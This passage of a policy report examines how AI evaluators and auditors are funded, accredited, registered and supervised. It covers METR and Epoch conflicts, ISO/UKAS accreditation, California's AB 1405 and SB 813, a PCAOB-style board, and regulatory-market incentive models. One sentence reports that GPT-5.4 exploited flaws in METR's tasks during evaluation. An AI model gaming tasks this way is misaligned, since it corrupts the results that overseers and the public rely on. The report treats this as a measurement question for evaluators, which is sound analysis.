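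Donated computing is harder to refuse. Barnes gives it as an example of why METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives", since several developers provide free model access for general research as well as for evaluations. If METR used $3 million of free access a year and had to start paying for it, it would need to raise that much more or do less research. A central fund could buy this access at the normal price, or a law could require developers to provide it during an assessment whatever the evaluator concludes. Free computing, which Transluce also gets from OpenAI, probably still creates a smaller conflict than a large fee, because an evaluator can't spend it on salaries.

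Disclosure helps readers judge such conflicts if it comes early enough. Epoch AI publishes the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more. It had learned the value of openness from its handling of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open. The late disclosure gave people a reason to doubt the score, although it did not show that the score was wrong.

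Individual evaluators have a conflict of interest if they own shares in a developer they assess. If a researcher leaves a developer for an evaluator and keeps $2 million of the developer's stock, a report that lowers the share price by 1% costs her $20,000. She could sell the shares, or the evaluator could keep her off that company's assessments. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

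Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Barnes notes that METR competes for researchers with AI companies, whose pay is soaring. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. But the field is small, and these periods would keep out people who have just left a developer, who often know best where its weaknesses are. A more practical rule might let them work for an evaluator immediately but bar them from assessing their former employer for a year or two.

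## How auditors are qualified and supervised

In most places anyone can work as an AI auditor. Britain has no professional body for the work, and California's register of AI auditors will not open until 2029. A hospital that receives a report on a chatbot from an unfamiliar laboratory therefore needs some other reason to trust the laboratory. Older professions have developed five kinds of institution to provide such reasons, listed here from lightest to strictest.

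| Institution | What someone checks | What a bad assessor risks |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Usually nothing in advance | Expulsion from a professional body, if there is one |
| Personal certification | Whether an individual has the right knowledge, often by exam | Loss of the certificate |
| Public register | Who the assessor is and what it has told the registrar | Removal from the register, and sometimes loss of the right to work |
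| Accreditation | Whether an organisation is competent and impartial | Loss of accreditation, and of clients who require it |
| Inspectorate | Whether the assessor did particular jobs properly | Fines and bans |

The first two concern individuals, and even a good auditor can produce a bad report. If the laboratory gives its certified auditor two days for a job that needs ten, the hospital gets a superficial report even though her certificate is genuine. A code of ethics may help her refuse the job, but only if refusing doesn't leave her worse off than agreeing.

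Registration can make a professional code of conduct harder to ignore. BCS, the British professional body for IT, wants every public-sector technology role to require registration and a code of conduct, with a public register for high-impact work such as automated decision-making.

### The accreditation chain

Accreditation covers whole organisations. If the hospital's vendor wants an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in Britain, the chain has four steps:

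1. International committees write the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the vendor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to any firm that certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for firms that certify AI management systems.
2. The national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses the certifier. It reads the certifier's procedures, checks its auditors' qualifications and watches them audit a real client. Accreditation bodies from other countries review UKAS in turn.
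3. The certifier audits the vendor and issues the certificate.
4. The hospital checks that UKAS has accredited the certifier, for example through UKAS's CertCheck service.

Accreditation matters because firms can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it. Britain and the EU countries each have a single national accreditation body, so a certifier can't choose a more lenient one in its own country. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete.

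UKAS does not repeat the certifier's audits. If a certifier does 200 audits a year and UKAS watches three, UKAS does not see the other 197, and the certifier's staff can take extra care with the three they know are being watched. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a certifier can audit properly, but weaker evidence that it did so for a particular vendor.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers what an audit team needs to know about AI and how to calculate the number of days an audit should take. Without it, a certifier could send auditors with no background in AI. The American body ANAB had accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier ten months earlier, so the first certifiers qualified before there were international rules for certifiers specific to AI. In September 2025 the UK government described accreditation for these certifiers as a pilot, which UKAS was developing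 under the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

### Why laboratories are harder to accredit

Laboratories that test products follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, use methods it has shown to be fit for purpose, and estimate the uncertainty of its results. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Accreditation covers specific tests, so a laboratory may be accredited for one test it sells but not for another.

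Proficiency testing works well for measuring lead in drinking water. An organiser can send 20 laboratories the same sample, containing a known amount of lead, and compare their results with that amount. Nobody has a reference chatbot with a known rate of dangerous advice. If one laboratory finds that a hospital's chatbot fails in 2% of conversations and another finds 6%, both may have measured correctly but used different questions.

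The uncertainty is also hard to estimate, because much depends on choices that no standard has settled. METR, for example, had to decide whether to count runs in which GPT-5.4 exploited flaws in the tasks. An accreditation assessor could check that a laboratory followed its written procedure for such runs, but would struggle to judge whether the procedure was right.

Red-teaming fits the standard worst, because its value comes largely from people trying things that no procedure lists. Laboratories could still take a kind of proficiency test, in which an organiser plants 20 weaknesses in a chatbot, gives every red team a week with it, and counts how many each team finds. A team that found 15 would be a better choice than one that found 4, at least for finding weaknesses like the planted ones.

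For now, a laboratory could most easily get accredited for running a fixed benchmark under fixed conditions. The result would be repeatable, which is useful, but a hospital might take the accreditation to mean that a chatbot with a good score is safe. Accreditation could also slow improvements in testing methods, because a laboratory has to validate each new method before using it under its accreditation, while the models it tests change every few months.

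### Britain started with people

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms.

Process certification would put a quality mark on a method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits. Customers would know better what they were buying, and a mark based on international standards could help British firms sell abroad. But assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, and a firm with a certified method may hesitate to improve it. The roadmap also warns that certification could suggest agreement on methods where there is none. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

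Accreditation would give firms a recognised mark of credibility, but they sell such different services that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. There were also few standards to accredit them against. The government concluded that the market wasn't mature enough for either approach to deliver its full benefits.

The government chose professionalisation, which had a similar problem because there was no agreed list of skills to certify. None of the existing AI assurance certificates came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms trained AI auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. The government therefore thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, and first asked a consortium to work out what a profession would need. Auditing may be the first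 specialism to get its own certificate.

Qualifying individual auditors first is reasonable while methods are changing, because an auditor who understands statistics and machine learning can learn a new test. However, it doesn't prevent a firm from giving an auditor two days to do a job that takes ten.

The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the other core members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that developers should give assurance firms.

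The consortium had finished none of these by late September, though all three were under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The sector still had no professional body and no agreed competency framework. Nearly four months is a short time for this kind of work, but the consortium's initial term is only a year. Some members also have their own interest in the outcome, since BCS offers professional qualifications, BSI sells certification and UKAS charges for accreditation. Most assurance firms take part only through an advisory group that techUK runs.

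### California's register

California chose a compulsory register for AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026, together with Senate Bill 813, which deals with state-designated verifiers. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

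An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. For example, California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, so a firm that audited this protocol would have to register. So would a firm that checked whether a frontier developer had followed its published safety framework, which California also requires. An evaluator that only measured whether a model could carry out a cyberattack probably would not have to register.

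The act doesn't require any company to hire an auditor. As of July 2026, California had not passed any requirement for independent AI audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 813* (2026).

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and files its contact details, its accreditations, the California laws it audits under and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, though the auditor may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes these filings with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The act requires audit teams to be competent, but the agency doesn't have to test their competence before issuing a registration number.

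The main independence rules are:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such an interest.
- An auditor may not assess its own work, including controls that it helped design or run for the client.
- Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
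- Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the client must wait 12 months before joining the audit team.

These rules are stricter than those in Illinois about auditors reviewing their own work, but they still let the audited company pay the auditor. They also let an auditor start discussing a job with the client the day after the audit ends, so she may be hoping for an offer while she writes the report.

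Each report must list the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. This is one of the most useful rules in the act, because a client could otherwise withhold unfavorable records and still receive a clean report. But the report goes to the client, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Any member of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees for reporting it to the agency or the attorney general. The agency may then investigate. It can refer the case to the attorney general, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The act sets no fines of its own and does not provide for routine inspections, so the agency will depend heavily on complaints. New York City's hiring law also relied on complaints, and the city received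 very few.

Licensed accountants must also register, but they satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the act, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This partly addresses the board's complaint, recorded in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), that an earlier draft might lead to two regulators overseeing the same people.

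The agency estimated that the earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000, which would be a serious expense for a small non-profit, though trivial for Deloitte. The legislature could avoid such high fees by paying part of the cost itself.

### Is a register premature?

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed the bill. In their view, AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no comprehensive audit standards, no framework for auditors' conduct and too few resources for such complex work. They argued that whether an auditor is a third party matters less than whether the auditor has to meet professional standards and faces consequences for misconduct. They also argued that audits without standards could be expensive and inconsistent,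 and could damage trust in auditing.

BSA, a software industry association, made a related argument against SB 813 in August 2026, saying California should build on national and international accreditation instead of creating its own regime.

The Assembly committee's analysis drew the opposite conclusion from the Chamber's argument: if the main obstacle to AI audits is that nobody has decided who may do them and what rules they must follow, the legislature can remove it by deciding. Supporters also expect a register to help standards develop. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) that a new field needs structure to grow.

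The enacted text meets the Chamber's demand for rules on conduct much better than its demand for standards. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". As in Illinois, two auditors could therefore do very different work and both comply. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the register is a first step and that safety audits work best when they are done against a defined standard.

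On balance, the supporters have the better case, because the act mostly burdens auditors and does not force any company to buy an audit. The published procedures would also let buyers and researchers compare methods, which should make it easier to agree on standards. The Chamber's worry about false confidence is still justified, because auditors must show their registration number in every advertisement, but the notice that the state does not endorse them only has to appear on the agency's website.

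### How the PCAOB supervises financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Until then, accounting firms largely reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean review around the time Enron collapsed.

The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal financial regulator. A firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a listed company. The board writes the auditing standards, which need the SEC's approval. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the audit team, usually concentrating on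 the parts most likely to go wrong.

If a firm breaks the rules, the board can fine it, bar individuals from the work or cancel the firm's registration. As of 2024, its largest fine on a single firm was $25 million, against KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had shared answers to training tests. The case also shows the risk of relying on exams to show that auditors are competent.

In 2023 inspectors judged that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and for the Big Four it fell from 26% to 20%. These rates don't apply to all audits, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review for their higher risk. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

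High deficiency rates after two decades could equally mean that inspections don't work or that inspectors are demanding. A 2016 study by the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux gives better evidence. It compared foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them with those whose governments refused. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial like the one in Gujarat, but both studies suggest that auditors work more carefully when someone may check their work.

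### An AI equivalent

An AI version of the PCAOB would register the auditors of frontier developers, set rules for their work, inspect some of it and punish serious failures. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), by Manheim and colleagues, argues for a standing board partly because fixed standards would quickly go out of date.

The closest proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal institute that tests AI models, would license private verifiers. CAISI would set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive their audit results, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the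 draft does not include regular inspections of the verifiers' own files, which are the core of the PCAOB's work.

The Chamber's objection applies here too. The PCAOB could start with the accounting profession's existing standards and improve them over time, but an AI board would have no such rulebook. An inspector could still find bad audits without knowing how to prove that a model is safe. If an auditor reported that a developer's monitoring covered every AI agent, the inspector could ask which logs the auditor read, whether it tested the monitor, and why it accepted an explanation for missing records. A board could start with rules on evidence, independence and disclosure, and wait to set rules on technical methods until experts agree on more of them.

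Funding an AI board should be manageable. Listed companies and brokers pay a compulsory levy for the PCAOB, whose 2025 budget was about $400 million, so the accounting firms it inspects don't control its income. An AI board would supervise perhaps ten developers' audits. Thirty staff at the $400,000 per person assumed earlier would cost $12 million a year, or 0.012% of revenue if shared among developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. If five audit firms had to pay instead, each would owe $2.4 million, which could drive the smaller ones out. Anthropic has also suggested a licensing system, with government or pooled funding for the evaluators themselves.

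Finding the 30 people would be harder. They would have to come largely from the few hundred who already do this work, so inspectors would often know the auditors they inspected and might hope to work for them. The PCAOB has had this problem even though it recruits from a much larger profession. KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed the paperwork for those audits again. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

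Several rules could reduce the risk of capture. By law, only two of the PCAOB's five board members may be or have been certified accountants. An AI board could reserve most of its seats for people from outside the developers and audit firms. Inspectors could face a waiting period before joining a firm they had inspected. Because there are so few audits, the board could also examine part of every one, which would make a leaked inspection list much less useful.

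Publishing the findings would also help. American law keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to cooperate, but it hides useful information from clients and investors. An AI board could publish its criticisms along with the firm's response, and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

The board should probably be separate from CAISI. CAISI tests many models under voluntary agreements, so it depends on developers' goodwill and may not want to upset them by disciplining an auditor they like. It would also supervise private firms that do work similar to its own.

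Separation would not protect an AI board from politicians. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and can remove them. In 2025 the SEC's new leadership pushed out the PCAOB's chair, and the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. That provision was dropped in the Senate. A law could give an AI board a protected levy and its members fixed, staggered terms, but Congress could later change that law.

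## State-licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Under a proposal called regulatory markets, companies would have to buy oversight from government-licensed private verifiers, but each could choose its verifier. California adopted part of the idea in September 2026. But no company there has to hire a verifier, and the act doesn't require the state to check whether the verifiers' clients become safer.

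### How a regulatory market would work

Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop it as an answer to two problems. Governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements for AI. The industry bodies that write technical standards are better at this, but they also end up settling questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination, without answering to voters. The proposal divides the work as follows:

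1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Private firms apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the market must sign a contract with a licensed firm, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government keeps checking the results, and suspends or revokes the licences of firms that fall short.

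Hadfield and Clark call these firms private regulators because, besides auditing their clients, they could write rules for them, demand continuous access to data and, with the government's authority, collect fines.

One proposed example is red-teaming for biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. A panel of experts would license firms whose work justifies "high confidence" that a model doesn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would re-examine the firms often and make its requirements more specific as it learned.

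Competition is meant to make oversight cheaper and technically better. Suppose the government requires that hospital chatbots give dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. One verifier has nurses read a large sample of transcripts and charges $200,000 a year. Another builds software that picks out suspicious conversations for the nurses to read, and charges $50,000. If both keep their clients within the limit, a chatbot vendor can choose the cheaper one and patients still get the protection the government requires. Hadfield and Clark expect the chance to win this business to attract investors and engineers who would never work for a government agency.

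They also want the market to be international. Each country would set its own outcomes and license whichever verifiers met them, so a company could use one verifier in several countries without those countries agreeing on a single set of rules. An international market would also have more clients, which would support more verifiers.

### How competition can reward leniency

In Hadfield and Clark's design, verifiers compete on price and efficiency but not on strictness, because every licensed firm must achieve the same outcome. The design works only if the government can measure that outcome. If it can't, the $50,000 verifier may be cheap because its nurses read very little, and the vendor may prefer it for that reason.

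Self-driving car accidents are common enough that a government could compare verifiers by counting them, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose two verifiers each oversee two frontier developers. Each of the careful verifier's clients has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and each of the careless verifier's clients has a 1% chance. After ten years, the careless verifier would still have an 82% chance of a clean record, compared with 98% for the careful one. The government probably couldn't tell them apart from results alone until after a catastrophe had happened.

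The expert panel in the biological weapons example is a sensible way around this problem, but it would judge the verifiers' methods and evidence, not their results. The government would then need much of the expertise it was supposed to get from the market.

A verifier with fewer clients depends more on each one, too. If five verifiers share 1,000 chatbot vendors equally, a verifier that loses one client loses 0.5% of its business, compared with half if the five share ten frontier developers. The threat to revoke a licence is also weaker in a small market, because if only two verifiers are capable, closing one would give the other a monopoly.

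Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a type of AI. They suggest limiting each verifier's market share and making it easier for clients to switch verifiers. Easier switching would help clients leave strict verifiers as well as inefficient ones.

They also recognise that verifiers may help clients cheat, and that the model fails if governments don't pay for proper supervision. They point out that before 2008, credit rating agencies had neither formal oversight nor liability for their mistakes. Supervising five or ten verifiers should be easier than supervising 1,000 companies, but this advantage largely disappears for frontier AI, where there may be about as many verifiers as developers.

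### A model of the verifiers' incentives

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study which payments would keep verifiers careful. The players are verifiers and AI companies, and a government sets the payments.

Each verifier first chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. Investing costs it 1 unit of profit and lets it catch 60% of unsafe companies. If it doesn't invest, it catches none. The companies see its choice, then race in pairs to bring a new AI system to market. A company that skips safety work saves money and moves faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the verifier catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one.

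Companies can follow one of three strategies: always work safely, never work safely, or work safely only when they face a good verifier.

Verifiers are most useful where companies would cut corners but society would prefer them not to. In the basic model, if skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, society prefers caution once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%, but companies without a verifier become cautious only at about 78%. Both thresholds are so high partly because the model includes only the company's own losses from a disaster. Adding harm to outsiders makes the case for verifiers much stronger.

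Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay verifiers. Under a "bounty" scheme, it pays them for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" scheme, it pays every verifier but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table gives a verifier's profit when the payment is 1.2 units, as in the paper's main simulations.

| What the companies do | Bounty, good verifier | Bounty, poor verifier | Vigilant, good verifier | Vigilant, poor verifier |
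|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only under a good verifier | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a good verifier deters companies from cutting corners and then has no one to catch. It earns nothing from the tools it paid for, so it stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Raising the bounty doesn't help when companies adapt this way, because a good verifier still catches no one. In the simulations, almost no verifiers invest in the long run, and companies behave as if there were no verifiers.

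The vigilant scheme pays verifiers for deterrence. When companies adapt to the verifier, a good verifier keeps its payment and a poor one loses it, so investing in quality is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost. Many verifiers in the simulations do invest, and companies become safer. But some don't, apparently because once companies always work safely, a poor verifier earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Verifiers then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return.

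Very large payments also keep verifiers punishing companies for risks that society would accept, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. In their model, a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate would deter all the unsafe behaviour that society wants stopped, but would overregulate far more than private verifiers. Private verifiers stop investing where they can't change companies' behaviour, whereas the government regulator never stops.

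### Which assumptions matter

The vigilant scheme depends most on the government finding out when a verifier has missed something. In the model it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a poor verifier's failure with probability q. When companies adapt to the verifier, a poor one now keeps its payment g with probability 1 − q, so being good pays only if:

g − 1 > g × (1 − q), which means g > 1/q

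With a payment of 1.2 times the cost of good tools, the government would have to discover more than 83% of failures. If it discovered only one in ten, the payment would have to exceed ten times that cost. A government able to discover most failures would already have a strong testing institute. Bova and colleagues accept this, and describe private verifiers and government monitoring as complements.

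The model also matches companies with verifiers instead of letting companies choose. It therefore leaves out the main worry about regulatory markets, that companies will shop for a lenient verifier. Bova and colleagues assume that good verifiers earn less, partly because they expect companies to pay more to verifiers that judge them favourably, but they don't model collusion or capture. They also don't let companies operate without a verifier.

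The simulations use 50 verifiers and 50 companies that gradually copy whoever is doing best. The real market has perhaps ten frontier developers and a handful of evaluators, which would behave differently because each could plan around the others, so the exact numerical results shouldn't be given much weight. The argument against bounties is more robust because it depends only on companies noticing how good their verifier is.

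### What California enacted

As enacted, SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants have to submit, which criteria they must meet and how they can lose the designation. The act sets no date for designating the first IVO.

Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts, can manage conflicts of interest and can stay free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings.

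The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must consider six kinds of problem:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

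Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency finishes its criteria at the deadline, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest. Each report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes to its application details or to governance or funding that bears on its independence. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

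These reports don't have to say how many systems the IVO examined, how many it found unsafe or what harm those systems later caused. The state will know a verifier's methods and funding but may not know its results, even though results decide whether a verifier keeps its licence in Hadfield and Clark's design. An IVO that followed its published methods and missed every serious fault would not clearly meet any of the six grounds, except perhaps the one on competence.

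The act expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO. A company might still hire one to reassure customers, or to use the same assessor for the audit that Illinois will require of large frontier developers from 2028.

### What the legislature took out

Earlier versions offered a much bigger reward for certification, in the form of legal protection.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the terms for verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit over injury or damage |
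|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2025 Senate hearing | The attorney general | Certification defeats the claim, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional |
| After that hearing | The attorney general | The court presumes that a certified system's developer took reasonable care, but evidence can overcome this |
| July 2026 | A new seven-member commission | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |
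| As enacted | The Government Operations Agency | The same as in July 2026 |

Suppose a certified hospital chatbot tells a patient to take a double dose of painkiller, and the vendor had ignored earlier complaints about the same mistake. Under the first version, the patient would probably lose a lawsuit, because ignoring complaints is careless but not intentional. Under the second, the patient could use the complaints to overcome the presumption. Under the enacted text, the court weighs the audit and the complaints together.

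Removing legal protection greatly weakens a vendor's reason to hire a verifier. Suppose a vendor expects lawsuits to cost it $1 million a year, and certification costs $150,000. A near-complete defence might save it $900,000 and a presumption in its favour $300,000, but an audit that the court merely takes into account, as in the enacted version, might save $50,000. On these invented figures, the vendor would buy certification under the first two versions but not under the enacted one.

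But the full defence would have given every certificate the same protection, so a vendor would have had good reason to choose the easiest verifier. Under the enacted text, the patient's lawyer can point out that the verifier ran only 50 conversations and never asked about complaints. A thorough audit should therefore help a vendor more than a superficial one, although the overall incentive to seek verification is weaker than it would have been under the full defence.

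The legislature also removed some useful checks that would at least have tied a verifier's future to its results. The 2025 versions let the attorney general revoke a verifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm, and they required verifiers to report the combined results of their assessments.

The proposed commission was dropped in August 2026. It would have written two sets of voluntary standards, one for complying with state law and a stricter one for companies that went well beyond it. IVOs would have judged companies against the stricter set. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis estimated that the ongoing cost would probably be tens of millions of dollars, which may help explain why the commission was dropped. The California Chamber of Commerce had also objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about medicine, finance,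 transport and every other field that uses AI.

Without the commission, the agency will look at existing standards and consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. This is cheaper and leaves verifiers free to invent methods, as Hadfield and Clark want. But nobody is now responsible for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. If one verifier accepts a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and another insists on 1 in 100,000, both could keep their designations.

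The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and approved the final text by 37 to 0. The bill had become easier to support, presumably in part because it now required little of AI companies.

### Fathom's case and its critics

Fathom, the organisation behind the bill, announced its passage on 31 August (Fathom, 2026). According to the legislature's analyses, Fathom argues that independent experts can update their methods much faster than a legislature can amend a law. It also expects verified companies to win business from competitors in a "race to the top", and thinks one state's verifiers could become a national standard if Congress doesn't act.

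The argument about speed is convincing. The race to the top is less certain because it requires customers to know which verifiers are strict. The annual reports will help them compare methods, but customers who check only for the state designation will reward leniency, as they can with private certificates.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 bill warned of a race to the bottom, in which verifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards and the attorney general might not have the capacity to keep watching them. Its main objection was to the legal defence. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems with certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and can't be sued when one kills a pedestrian. Companies would also have a reason not to look for such problems, because not knowing about them would make it harder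 to show that any harm was intentional.

The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts already consider whether a defendant followed good safety practices, so a meaningful certificate would help a careful company even without special protection. The enacted text is largely consistent with their position, so its clause on lawsuits may change very little.

Other opponents worried more about who would do the verifying. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity objected to handing a public responsibility to private organisations, and doubted that anyone in the country except perhaps Fathom itself could meet the bill's original qualifications. If very few organisations qualify, companies will have little choice of verifier and the state will hesitate to remove any of them. The coalition's doubt doesn't show that Fathom meant to profit from the bill.

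The industry was divided. TechNet, a trade association, feared that each state would define good practice differently. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported SB 813 and the companion act that sets up the auditor register, while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. OpenAI risked little by supporting SB 813, since the act doesn't require it to do anything.

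### Other states and Congress

Other states are starting smaller. Virginia chose a feasibility study. TechNet's letter on SB 813, quoted in the July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and a proposal for IVOs in Ohio's HB 628. A study can estimate how many verifiers exist and what they would charge. A pilot could go further and have several verifiers assess the same product. Comparing their findings would provide some of the first direct evidence on whether cheaper verifiers are more lenient.

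The Great American AI Act, the federal draft under which CAISI would license verifiers, is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because it would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to staff, records and unredacted materials. It would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it, so a company couldn't pass by promising very little. CAISI would publish summaries of the results and refer possible violations for enforcement. CAISI could therefore compare verifiers' findings, though developers would still choose who assessed them.

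The draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has not become law. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and its unfinished bills will lapse.

Anthropic has taken different positions on licensing evaluators. In June it published a framework for a law that would require developers of advanced AI to hire an independent evaluator within six months of enactment, and it suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators. In October, Politico published a confidential bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, that would not require evaluators to have a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company plans to rewrite the bill's wording on overriding state laws.

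One can reasonably argue against requiring licences while so few evaluators exist, because a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire, and a hostile government could refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it disliked. But without a licence or some other minimum standard, a developer could meet its duty by hiring a friendly evaluator with little experience.

Publication would reduce that danger by letting outsiders judge the evaluator's work. Under Anthropic's June framework, the evaluator would have to publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its main claims, and would be largely free to publish its concerns. In California, by contrast, the state will approve the verifiers, but SB 813 doesn't require them to publish what they find.

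## What public research gives to commercial testers

California will expect its verifiers to propose their own benchmarks and methods, which few could afford to develop from scratch. Public research already supplies some of the tools. METR and Apollo Research run evaluations on Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. But Inspect hasn't yet led to an accredited test that a hospital could buy. The American institute, CAISI, has stopped publishing its research.

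### From a research result to a service

If researchers found a good way to measure how often medical chatbots recommend a dangerous dose, turning it into a service that a hospital could rely on would probably take six steps. Inspect, a tool for running such tests, covers about the first half of them.

| Step | For the dosing test | For Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| New method | Researchers publish questions and marking rules | Done |
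| Validation | Other teams repeat the results and check that scores predict real mistakes | Partly done, and it depends on the test |
| Shared software | Any laboratory can run the test | Done |
| Reference measurement | A trusted body measures a frozen chatbot, and laboratories compare their results with its figure | Missing |
| Standard | A committee fixes the procedure and the form of the report | Missing |
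| Accredited service | An accreditation body confirms that a laboratory can do the test properly | Missing |

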